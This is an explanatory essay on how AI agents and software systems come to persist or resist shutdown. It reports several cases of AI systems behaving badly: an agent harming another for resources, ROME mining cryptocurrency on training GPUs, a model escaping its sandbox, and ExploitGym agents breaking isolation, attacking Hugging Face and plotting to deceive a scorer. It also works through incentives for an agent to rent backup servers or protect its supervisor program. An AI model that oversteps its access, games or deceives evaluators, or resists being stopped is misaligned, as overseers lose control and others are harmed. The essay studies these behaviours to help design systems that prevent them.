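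Avoiding the poison might even have made sense for an agent that cared only about the task. The models that complied every time advanced fewer than seven squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. They probably died before reaching the treasure, and an agent that expects this has little reason to set out. The researchers could have separated this motive from self-preservation by making the poison slow enough for the agent to collect the treasure first. An agent that cared only about the task would then go, while one that valued its survival more would still refuse.

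The agents' notes are no more reliable as a guide to what they did. One agent, which had 343 units of energy, wrote in its memory that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation". It then stayed where it was, although several energy sources were two moves away and each would have provided 50 units and used four.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models. The experiment shows that some models will harm another agent to get resources when a prompt ties those resources to staying alive. When the operations assistant's budget runs out, its work stops until somebody adds money. A developer who writes "you will die when the budget reaches zero" would be adding the link to survival.

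### An agent that diverted compute during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes an incident involving real processors that occurred while developers were training the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs.

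The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the model starting the actions that caused it. The agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

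*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" would normally mean that the mining served some further goal, but the account doesn't identify one. It also doesn't give the number of incidents, reproduce their logs or describe an experiment to isolate the cause, so several explanations remain possible.

The agent may have been exploring. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and those that happen to precede a reward become more common even if they contributed nothing to it. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* favours an explanation of this kind. The model could also have reproduced a sequence of mining commands it had learned from its training material, which included terminal sessions and code from more than 20,000 repositories.

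Another possibility is that the agent followed malicious material that it found while working. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity watchdog, that malicious add-ons for AI agents can trick users into running mining software. The warning shows that such material exists, but not that ROME came across any. The team's log comparison makes a break-in that bypassed the agent unlikely, but it doesn't rule out this possibility, because an agent that obeyed a malicious file would also appear in the logs as the one that started the mining.

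Finally, the agent may have been acquiring resources for a purpose of its own. This is the most worrying explanation and has the least support. Mining took compute away from the agent's training, and nothing in the account indicates that the agent received the proceeds or spent them on keeping itself running. The account also doesn't link the mining to a budget or a low resource reading, so the case is not evidence that resource management caused the behaviour. It would help to know who received the coins, whether the mining commands were in a file the agent had just read, and whether the behaviour came back after the team removed all outside material.

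### Budgets held outside the agent

The operator can limit an agent's spending without relying on the agent to track costs or decide when to stop. Avilla (2026) demonstrates this in *Budgets* with an agent on Anthropic's platform that researches a market and is told to continue until it is confident that its report is complete. The operator sets a cost cap when starting the session. The platform adds up the cost of the model's work, including any subagents' work, and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap.

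Avilla set the cap at ten cents. The agent had made eleven tool calls, spent twelve cents and written nothing when the platform paused it. It exceeded the cap because the platform checks the total only between calls to the model, so a call that goes over the cap still finishes. The pause left the files and the conversation intact. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and completed the report for a total of 1.83 dollars. The job cost about eighteen times the original cap, but a person decided whether it was worth the money.

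Docker's *Budget* describes similar limits on money, tokens or working time for its agents. A run that exceeds a limit stops with a message naming that limit. Runs without a declared budget have no limit. On Anthropic's platform, an operator can't add a cap to a session that started without one.

The pause matters as much as the cap because an agent that can resume its work has less reason to rush or look for more money. An operator can also leave the countdown out of the agent's context, which removes the signal that set off context anxiety. But the agent then can't plan for the limit, and the cap may interrupt a job. Anthropic suggests combining an advisory task budget with an enforced limit on the length of each response, but that puts a countdown back in the model's context.

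A cap limits only what it measures. Avilla's cap covers the cost of the model's tokens in a single session, so it would not have counted the processors and network connections ROME used for mining. It also would not stop an agent with permission to start new sessions from opening another. Operators therefore also need limits on the whole account, computing power and outside connections.

They also have to decide who may raise the cap. Avilla mentions that the platform can notify a supervisor program, which then decides whether a paused session should continue. At the kitchen importer, requests to raise the cap should go to the manager through a channel that the operations assistant can't use. The assistant reads the office mailbox and has a payment account, so if requests were emailed to the office and it could approve routine ones, it could end up granting itself more money.

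## How fault recovery can keep a system running without any goal

A cost cap can keep an agent paused until a person steps in, but most recovery mechanisms restart a stopped program without human approval. Owners usually want this, since most programs that stop unexpectedly have crashed, though it can also undo a deliberate stop.

### What each recovery feature preserves

The simplest recovery feature is a retry. If the operations assistant requests a figure from the stock database and gets no response within two seconds, a few lines of code send the request again, usually up to a fixed number of times. A retry preserves a single request, but it doesn't help if the assistant crashes, because the retry code crashes with it.

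A checkpoint saves the assistant's progress at intervals. If the assistant saves after every tenth invoice and crashes during the 47th, it can resume at the 41st. It then processes six invoices a second time, which is harmless if it is only checking them but expensive if it is paying them. Something other than the checkpoint has to restart the assistant after a crash.

A watchdog is a separate program that checks for a regular signal from the assistant and restarts the assistant when the signal stops. This keeps the assistant running without any goal, but it saves nothing about what the assistant was doing, so without a checkpoint the work starts again from the beginning.

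With replication, several copies run on different machines, and a controller starts a new one whenever the count falls below a set number. The service keeps running even if individual copies fail. A scheduled wake-up, such as the assistant's half-hourly timer, preserves only an entry in a schedule, so nothing has to be running between wake-ups.

Suppose the office manager wants the assistant to stop, so she ends its process. After a minute without a signal, the watchdog starts the assistant again, and the same thing happens when she ends it a second time. The watchdog's only rule is to start the program after sixty seconds without a signal, although the restarts look like resistance to her. Nothing in that rule represents a person, an order or a shutdown. The watchdog can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash because both produce the same missing signal.

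Replication is harder to stop by hand. If a controller keeps three copies running and replaces a missing one within thirty seconds, a manager who ends one copy a minute will never get below two. If she ends all three at once, the controller, which is a separate program, starts three more. To stop them for good, she has to change the number of copies in the controller's settings from three to zero.

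That one change is enough, and well-designed supervisor programs have a stop command that makes it. Problems are more likely when different people added the recovery features at different times. The manager may switch off the watchdog without knowing about the timer, which then starts the assistant on Saturday morning.

### The worm that ran overnight

Engineers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center ran into this problem decades ago. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software meant to use the centre's more than 100 Alto computers, many of which were idle at night except for a memory test. A worm consisted of segments, each on its own machine. In the simplest design, every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy.

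To fill a vacancy, a segment went through the network addresses in order and checked whether each machine was idle. If a machine replied that it was, the segment sent it a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of its own program as the startup file. A worm could not take a machine that was running something else. The segments also sent each other regular status reports. When a segment had sent no report for too long, the others treated it as failed, removed it from their lists and selected one of the remaining segments to find a replacement.

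The worms did useful work. One showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had asked for. Every segment of the alarm clock held the full list of calls, so the calls could still be made if a machine was lost.

The first worm Shoch and Hupp built had no task. They called it the existential worm and wrote that "its sole purpose in life is to stay alive". Anybody could reclaim a machine by restarting it, and the worm would then find another. This happened too rarely to test the replacement mechanism properly, so they gave each segment of the worm a timer that ended it after a random interval. The worm maintained its number of segments, although no individual segment did anything to protect itself.

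Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines and found dozens of computers dead in the morning. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Each crash left the worm short of a segment, so a surviving segment, possibly on a machine in a locked room, searched for another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected, but did not establish, that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, which prevented new segments from starting properly.

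The worm's rule was to find another machine whenever it had too few segments. No new segment worked, so it always had too few and kept searching. Restarting the dead machines gave it more machines to use. "The 'Worm' Programs" describes it as "still hungrily looking for new segments", but the search can be predicted from the rule without assuming hunger.

The engineers stopped the worm with a packet they had prepared for such an emergency. It instructed every running segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. The packet reached the segments that were applying the rule, so the worm was gone, although about 100 dead machines remained.

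A worm could also grow without any corruption. If two segments are running at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the repeater in the middle, each stops receiving reports from the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, four machines are running a worm that should have two. Shoch and Hupp made their worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information, and by having a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports, because it was probably the faulty one. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" that could shrink or stop a worm that grew past a limit. After that, the worms ran until somebody stopped them, in one case for over a month.

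### When an overload outlasts its cause

Retries can produce a similar loop in a service that never copies itself. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and co-authors, gave a common name to breakdowns in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the disturbance ends.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and its users send 800. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's software tries again, up to two more times. When a share $p$ of all attempts fails, the number of attempts per second is

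$$D = 800\,(1+p+p^2).$$

On a normal day $p$ is close to zero and $D$ is 800. Then a fault halves the service's capacity for a minute. Requests arrive faster than the service can process them, so a queue builds up. Soon each request waits so long that the user's software times out before the service gets to it. Nearly every attempt now fails, so $p$ approaches 1 and $D$ approaches 2,400.

The fault is then repaired and capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second. But 2,400 attempts are arriving each second, so the queue keeps growing, attempts still time out and the retries continue. The service runs at full capacity but does almost no useful work, although users still want only the 800 requests a second that it handled before.

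This assumes that work on timed-out requests is wasted. If the service could reject excess requests without using any capacity, and worked only on those whose senders were still waiting, it would complete 1,000 a second. Since only 800 new ones arrive each second, the backlog would shrink and the overload would end by itself. The loop occurs only if old requests in the queue delay new ones and the service doesn't detect that a sender has stopped waiting.

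When work is wasted, the overload ends only at a much lower rate of new requests than the rate at which it began. Each new request can lead to three attempts, so the operator has to cut new requests below about 333 a second before the queue starts to clear. Once it has cleared, the service can take 800 again. Limiting retries to a tenth of new requests would have prevented the problem, because attempts would then peak at 880 a second, which the service can handle.

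*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it can handle its load only as long as nothing disturbs it. The example service is vulnerable at any load between 333 and 1,000. Whether a disturbance causes a lasting overload also depends on its size and duration, since a very short one ends before the queue is long enough to cause timeouts. Operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. In one of the paper's examples, a database that can answer 300 requests a second serves 3,000 with the help of a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests. If the cache fails, the database can receive ten times as many requests as it can answer.

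Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and described 22, at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, including unnoticed bugs, and around 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Incidents with a reported duration most commonly lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers recovered from over 55% of the failures by directly reducing the load. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures.

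These counts come from outages serious enough for a public report, and the researchers had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a sustaining loop was present. The counts don't show what share of all faults turn metastable, which is probably small. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, describes metastable failures as rare, and retries and similar mechanisms as effective against the vast majority of failures.

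In a more recent outage, problems continued long after the first fault was gone. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), errors in its DynamoDB database service began late on 19 October 2025 and ended within three hours, but the whole event lasted until the following afternoon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that EC2, which rents out virtual servers, had problems for about twelve hours after DynamoDB recovered. The timing alone doesn't establish that a loop sustained the problems, since an ordinary backlog also takes time to clear.

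Bronson and co-authors, quoted in Brooker (2021), regard the feedback loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure. For someone investigating an AI agent that won't stay off, the equivalent advice is to look for what keeps restarting it before looking for what first started it.

### The homeostat and a test of flexibility

An overload that continues after its cause is fixed, or a worm that replaces its lost parts, might seem goal-like. One way to test whether a system has a goal is to block its usual means and see whether it reaches the same result another way, as Dennett's chess computer was likely to do.

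Retry loops mostly fail this test. If the stock database moves to a new address, the retry code keeps calling the old address until it reaches its retry limit. If an engineer turns off retries during an overload, nothing takes their place and the overload ends. If someone renames the program file that a watchdog starts, the watchdog will keep trying the old name. The Xerox worm does a little better because it tries another machine when one is busy, but it only moves down a list of addresses. When the fault was apparently in the program it was copying, it repeated the same step on machine after machine.

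In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected electromagnetic units. Each unit had a magnet that could swing away from its central position, and a movement in one unit affected the others, whose movements affected it in turn. When a magnet swung too far, a stepping switch changed the connections, and it kept changing them until the magnets settled.

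In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby reports a run with three units in a ring. Unit 2 moved in the same direction as unit 1, unit 3 moved in the same direction as unit 2, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 in the opposite direction to its own movement. If we write $+1$ for "same direction" and $-1$ for "opposite", the effect of a movement in unit 1 after one trip around the ring has the sign

$$(+1)(+1)(-1) = -1,$$

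so the ring opposed any disturbance and was stable. Ashby then reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 3. The product became $(+1)(-1)(-1) = +1$, and every movement now reinforced itself. The magnets swung out of range and the stepping switch began to change the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. It stopped when that connection had reversed as well, which made the product $(-1)(-1)(-1) = -1$ and restored stability. The machine had compensated for a change that nobody had told it about.

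Di Paolo (2006) describes such a system as a regulator that copes with small, frequent disturbances and reorganises itself when its circumstances change more permanently. A retry handles only the small, frequent disturbances. In a passage quoted on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby imagines the homeostat at the controls of a plane. If it first makes the plane's tilt worse, it continues only until the growing error changes its connections, and then it brings the plane level. In the overload example, by contrast, the retries continued however much damage they did.

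The homeostat searches by trial and error, in which, by Ashby's definition, each new trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". It can try only the settings on its switch, and it stops at the first one that works. An observer who knows this can predict its behaviour from the rule "keep changing the connections until the magnets settle", and assuming that it wants stability adds little. Passing the flexibility test therefore doesn't establish that behaviour is goal-directed, although failing it is good evidence that a simpler rule will do. The homeostat also doesn't resist being unplugged, because its reactions depend on the positions of its magnets and no setting of the switch affects the power supply.

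### A language model in the recovery path

Suppose the company's developer, tired of being woken at night, replaces the watchdog's fixed rule with a language model. When the assistant goes down, the model reads the error log, works out what went wrong and does whatever is needed to bring the assistant back. The model can edit configuration files, request new passwords and rent servers.

This recovery system could easily pass the flexibility test. The model can look for the program file if it has moved, or rent another server if the current one is broken. It can use one failed attempt to choose the next, and it isn't limited to a list that somebody wrote in advance. An engineer can no longer read the code to find out what it will do when a restart fails, so the best available prediction may well be that it will find some way to get the assistant running.

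The goal would still come from the developer, who told the model to keep the assistant running. But the developer meant only after a crash, and may not have written that down. If the manager shuts the assistant down by cancelling its password, the log records a failed login. A watchdog would keep restarting the assistant, but it still couldn't log in, so the manager's decision would stand. A model that treats the failed login as another fault could request a new password, much as OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox.

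Unlike the watchdog, however, a language model can read a log line such as "stopped by the office manager" and leave the assistant off. Whether it does probably depends, as in the shutdown tests, on how clearly its instructions rank a stop request against the work. The developer should therefore state that deliberate stops are final, and record each one where the recovery model checks before it acts. For more certainty, the developer can keep the permission to restart in ordinary code and let the model only diagnose the fault. The assistant may also behave differently once it can count on being restarted.

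### A drive built on purpose

Fault recovery is designed to make a system reliable, and it keeps the system running as a by-product. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) instead proposes building persistence into an agent deliberately. Shkolnikov argues that developers now write most of an agent's direction by hand, as schedules, retry rules and stopping conditions, and that these rules fail when circumstances change unexpectedly. An "artificial id" is an adaptive component that would replace some of these rules. It would influence whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, while a language model would work out how.

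Shkolnikov tested only whether such a drive can arise in something too simple to reason. In a simulated dish, a controller steered a body among sources of food and other signals. In the worlds that required sensing, the controller had just twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it ran out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to look for food, and none could observe how much time it had left. But controllers that kept the body near food lasted longer, so they had more chances to be copied.

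In the first world, an additional guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. The surviving controllers pushed backwards almost constantly instead of learning to steer by their sensors. This slowed the body so much that its heading stopped changing, and it came to rest just inside the feeding area. A steering program that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, so the process had settled on a shortcut that worked well enough.

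Shkolnikov then redesigned the world so that the guidance was out of date and a constant push no longer sufficed. The best constant push kept the body near the food 40.5% of the time. In three runs, the evolved controllers kept it there 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the handwritten program. When lifetime no longer depended on food, they did worse than the constant push, which is good evidence that unequal survival produced the skill.

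The third world resembles Ashby's experiment. Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor, so the learned steering led away from the food. Populations that could no longer change spent less than 1% of their time near it. Those that kept varying recovered in all three runs and did better than the best constant push. The typical weight on the food signal changed sign, just as the homeostat had reversed a connection.

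The population therefore passes the flexibility test, but a single controller fails it because it does not change during its life. Three runs per condition are too few for close comparisons between methods. Shkolnikov also states that the results do not establish self-preservation by an individual controller, and that nobody has yet tested the combination with a language model. The experiment did not include any attempt to switch the system off. It does show that behaviour can become organised around what prolongs it, even when nothing in the controller represents survival. But the designer chose the rule that linked food to survival, so this is not a case of unintended persistence.

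Ordinary fault recovery gives selection no variants to choose between, because a watchdog starts the same program every time. The Xerox worm may have produced a variant by accident, but that variant could not start a working copy of itself. A developer could unintentionally introduce variation by letting an agent edit its own startup instructions and having the supervisor restore the last version that ran for a day without crashing. Edits that keep the agent running would then accumulate, and one of them might be an instruction to skip the invoices that make it crash.

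## How the features combine

Memory, planning, a budget tracker or a payment account alone may give the operations assistant no reason to protect itself, but together they can make doing so worthwhile. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

### Paying to stay in service

Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of surviving each week without being permanently lost, for example to a server failure that destroys its notes. Renting a backup server raises that chance to 95%. The server costs 2, paid once at the start, and a week of the assistant's work is worth 1. If the assistant doesn't survive, the company starts a fresh copy, which does the same job but loses a fraction $m$ of the value, from 0 (just as good) to 1 (worthless).

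Write $s$ for the weekly chance of survival. The original assistant is still running in week $t$ with probability $s^t$. The company then gets work worth 1, and otherwise it gets work worth $1-m$ from the replacement. Over $H$ weeks, the expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[s^t+(1-s^t)(1-m)\big]=H(1-m)+m\sum_{t=1}^{H}s^t.$$

The first term on the right is the same whether or not the assistant rents the server. The gain from renting, before subtracting the cost, is therefore

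$$G=m\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(0.95^t-0.80^t\big).$$

With $m=1$, an assistant that looks one week ahead gains 0.15, and one that looks ten weeks ahead gains about 4.05. The gain first exceeds the cost of 2 at six weeks, when it reaches 2.08. At ten weeks, renting is worthwhile only if $m$ is above about 0.49. If the assistant looks ahead without limit, the gain at $m=1$ approaches 15, and renting is worthwhile if $m$ is above about 0.13.

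Each feature supplies one part of this calculation. Planning sets $H$, the number of weeks the assistant takes into account. Memory raises $m$, because a fresh copy lacks the notes that make the original useful. The assistant knows from resource tracking that its chances are only 80% and that spending money would improve them. Its tools, here a payment account and a way to rent a server, let it act on that forecast.

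If any part is missing, the gain is zero. With $H=0$ the sum has no terms, and with $m=0$ every term is zero. Without a forecast, the assistant has no reason to treat the two survival rates as different, so they cancel. Without the tool, the assistant cannot get the 95% rate.

Planning and memory also strengthen each other when a system has some of each. The table shows the gain for an assistant with both the forecast and the tool.

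| | Looks 2 weeks ahead | Looks 10 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Few useful notes ($m=0.2$) | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Many useful notes ($m=0.8$) | 0.33 | 3.24 |

A server that costs 2 is worth renting only if the assistant has both many notes and a long horizon. Better memory alone adds about 0.25 to the gain, and better planning alone adds about 0.73. A developer who added up these separate effects would expect a gain of about 1.06, a third of the true figure, and would conclude that the assistant had no reason to rent the server.

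### Replacement and restart

How hard an assistant is to replace depends on how much of what it knows would be lost with it, so more memory doesn't always make it harder to replace. If the next copy can read the assistant's notes, $m$ may stay close to zero however many notes there are.

The calculation also treats the replacement as equally bad every week, although a new copy would learn. If the replacement's work is worthless in its first week but its disadvantage halves every week after that, the gain from the backup server peaks at about 0.98, when the assistant looks ten weeks ahead. That is less than half the server's cost. A replacement that learns quickly can therefore remove the incentive even when it starts with nothing.

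Automatic restart also removes nearly all of the assistant's incentive to pay for persistence, while making the deployed system much more persistent. Suppose a supervisor program outside the assistant recovers it, notes included, after 99% of failures. Its weekly chance of staying in service is then 99.8% without the backup server and 99.95% with it. At $m=1$ and ten weeks, renting the server gains the assistant about 0.08, compared with 4.05 without automatic restart. Its chance of still being in service after ten weeks without renting the server rises from 11% to 98%, whereas the backup server alone would have raised it only to 60%.

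The assistant may instead gain a reason to protect the supervisor program. If somebody switched that program off, the assistant's expected service over the ten weeks would fall from 9.9 weeks to 3.6. Preventing this would be worth up to 6.3 weeks of service to an assistant with no other protection, more than the backup server was ever worth. The developer should therefore make sure the assistant can't change the supervisor's settings.

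### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the assistant values future tasks. A week's work is worth 1 to the company, but the assistant has a reason to pay for next week only if its own goal includes next week's work. If its goal is just to pay one supplier by Friday, work after Friday has no value to it. Because the calculation assumes this concern for the future, it can't show that memory, planning or any other feature would create it. However, an open-ended instruction such as "keep our deliveries on track" could create it.

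The calculation also assumes that the assistant picks whatever has the highest expected value, that its chances don't change from week to week, and that it doesn't care about having permission. An assistant that did care would value an unauthorised purchase less. As in the payment example, a language model may not reason this way at all. The calculation also covers only instrumental persistence. An agent that valued its own continuation as an end in itself might rent the server even if a perfect replacement were ready.

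### Correct parts that misbehave together

Features can also combine to keep a system running even when no part of it weighs costs and benefits. Telephone engineers call a related problem "feature interaction". Call waiting plays a tone when a second call reaches a busy line, and call forwarding sends the second call to another number. Each works well alone, but if a customer has both, somebody must decide which one handles the call.

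Suppose the operations assistant has three simple features. Its notes carry unfinished jobs over to the next session, a timer wakes it every half hour to continue those jobs, and a billing rule buys more credit whenever the balance is low and jobs are outstanding. Then a supplier that owes the company a refund goes out of business. The assistant's requests for the refund get no answer, so the job stays in its notes and the timer starts another attempt every half hour. These attempts use up credit, and the billing rule buys more.

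This is a self-sustaining loop, because every failed attempt leaves the job unfinished, which triggers the next attempt. The system also buys more running time than any useful work requires, which makes the purchase a persistence-favouring action. But an observer who knows the three rules can predict all of this without assuming that anything in the system steers towards continuing. The developer could have tested each rule separately and found no fault, since most test jobs can be finished. Six features give 57 combinations of two or more, and few developers will test them all.

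Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define functional agency by three conditions. A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The definition excludes a thermostat because it can't adapt. A language model meets the second condition only weakly, since it captures correlations between prompts and responses. Unlike fixed rules, it can adapt, but only to what is in its context. Tools let it act and observe the results, and memory can keep those results for the next attempt. A system of fairly simple parts could therefore meet the conditions better than any one part does.

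The paper argues for a position and doesn't test whether particular additions produce this effect. Its definition also concerns independence in choosing how to pursue a goal, which is weaker than independence in choosing the goal. A more capable assistant would still make the refund loop harder to predict, since after a few unanswered emails it might look up the liquidator or write to the supplier's former directors.

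### Selection by developers and users

Developers and users also decide which agents stay in use, and their choices can favour persistent ones even if nobody wants persistence. For example, a vendor might offer two versions of the assistant, one that stops when a job is done and one that ends every job by proposing another. The vendor keeps whichever version customers use for more hours a week, copies it with small changes, and compares again. After several rounds, its assistants may be very good at finding reasons to go on working. This could happen without the assistants forecasting their own survival, and even if the gain in the earlier calculation were zero throughout.

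*Scaffolded LLMs* makes a similar argument, which it calls speculative, about open-source agents, whose code anybody can fork (copy and develop further). Programmers may believe they are choosing for efficiency or capability, but the selection actually favours designs that get forked. The essay infers that designs able to recognise and exploit this selection, for instance by manipulating people, would be strongly favoured. It considers the most dangerous designs to be those that bypass the selection and spread on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes selection by those who deploy and use agents among seven factors that can lead to failures.

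Dan Hendrycks argues for a stronger version, in which natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation and dominance. The philosophical paper *The Selfish Machine* disputes this because evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above. In *The Resource Frame* (2025), Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI need not take the form of unified agents, points to another difference. Engineers can take a useful idea from one system and put it in another, which biological evolution can't do between separate species. The vendor, for example, could copy the stopping behaviour of its abandoned version into the successful one in an afternoon.

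These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will acquire a full set of animal drives, but selection can still have unwanted side effects, because the people directing it control only the traits they pay attention to. Dog breeders chose pugs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers use an assistant every day but may try to stop it only once or twice a year, so a tendency to resist being stopped could lose the vendor few sales. If the vendor also tested whether each version stopped readily, and dropped those that didn't, the same process would favour assistants that are easy to switch off.

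### Do useful services turn into agents?

Researchers disagree about whether a system assembled from useful parts has to become an agent. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that it doesn't. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains the idea with a future version of Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and every pun better than any human translator, but is still only a translation app. Drexler proposes building broad systems from many such services. According to a summary on the blog Bayesian Investor, normal software engineering produces components whose goals cover one specific output, and systems built from them don't need to develop much broader goals.

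In "The Resource Frame", Drexler describes today's systems as having "responsive agency", which means they apply intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, puts this more strongly, claiming that language models will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. This is true of a bare model, but a scaffold can include a timer that prompts the model every half hour.

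The opposing case is that customers won't be content with services. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to beat "tools", systems that only give answers for people to act on, both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is that a person who checks each step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process, so the pressure to remove that person grows as the software improves. Suppose the assistant needs ten minutes to prepare a payment and the manager needs ten to approve it. Removing her approval would double the speed. If a better model prepares the payment in one minute, removing her approval would cut the total from eleven minutes to one, making payments eleven times faster.

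Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. A system that can decide which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult a stored memory will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so it should never do worse than one. This resembles Tarsney's argument that a surviving agent can match the effects of its own absence by doing nothing, and it has similar limits. It assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. Gwern adds that the agent's horizon must be long enough for exploring to be worthwhile, so the argument about intelligence is also a reason for a larger $H$.

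*Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool might recommend putting itself in charge. If somebody asks it for the best plan using all available resources, the tool is one of those resources, and giving it control may well be the best plan. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links success on long tasks to "wanting" in a behavioural sense, but accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffold explicitly tries to give them some.

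The evidence favours Gwern on what people will build. The office manager stopped copying drafts into her mailbox because it was tedious, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly observes that companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. But Gwern's argument predicts systems that act, and a system can act without caring whether it is still running next month. Developers have a reason to add tools and lengthen plans, because both make a system more useful, but they don't have the same reason to make each instance irreplaceable. Most customers would rather have an assistant they can swap for a better one, though a vendor might prefer to make leaving difficult. Drexler's design would keep tasks bounded and services interchangeable, and a company could require both of an otherwise very capable agent.

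A third possibility is that agency arises in a group. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for cases in which combining innocuous independent systems produces qualitatively different goals or capabilities. In principle, a group of bounded services could have a goal that nobody could ascribe to any one of them. New capabilities and new goals need separate evidence, since a group can do more than its members can without having a new goal.

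### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

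METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, sent two staff members to investigate with a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the incident to tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents found another way to obtain the right answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that scorer worked.

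The communication channel is a good example of how features that were not meant to let agents organise can together make it possible. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but could all install software from one shared store, which was not designed to hide its users' activity from each other. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look around in the store, and many other agents were running at the same time, so there were others to find. Some agents also had budgets that lasted for days.

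To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Access to the scorer or information about it appeared as a reason in 97 records. Solutions or other agents' records appeared in 89, shared infrastructure or login details in 66, and helping other agents in 21. The categories overlap, and none concerns survival. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and a motive that an agent never put into words would not appear in them.

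The agents' actions are better evidence. Some of the group's experiments were likely to end or ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. In the earlier calculation, an assistant with ten weeks left can expect to complete 3.57 weeks of work, while one with a single week left can expect to complete 0.8, so the second has much less to lose. As that difference would suggest, recruiters in the group looked for agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated because volunteering would give up its own chance of passing. It then decided that the scorer would fail it anyway and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

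An agent that valued running for its own sake would not have considered its remaining time worthless just because it could no longer pass the test. Other agents had put the volunteers under considerable pressure, though, so some may have given in. Another agent removed its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Replaceability also seems to have mattered. The agent that started the main message board later met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent compressed its notes and handed them over so that the newcomer could continue the research. This corresponds to an $m$ close to zero in the calculation, at least for the shared work.

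Agents saved copies of their notes on the message board so the notes would survive when their working environments reset, which can look like self-preservation. But other agents tried to cause such resets, hoping to repair their targets or erase evidence of cheating, even though a reset would also have returned their own memory to an earlier state. Both behaviours make sense for agents that care about passing the test, but trying to cause a reset would be strange for agents that cared about keeping their memories.

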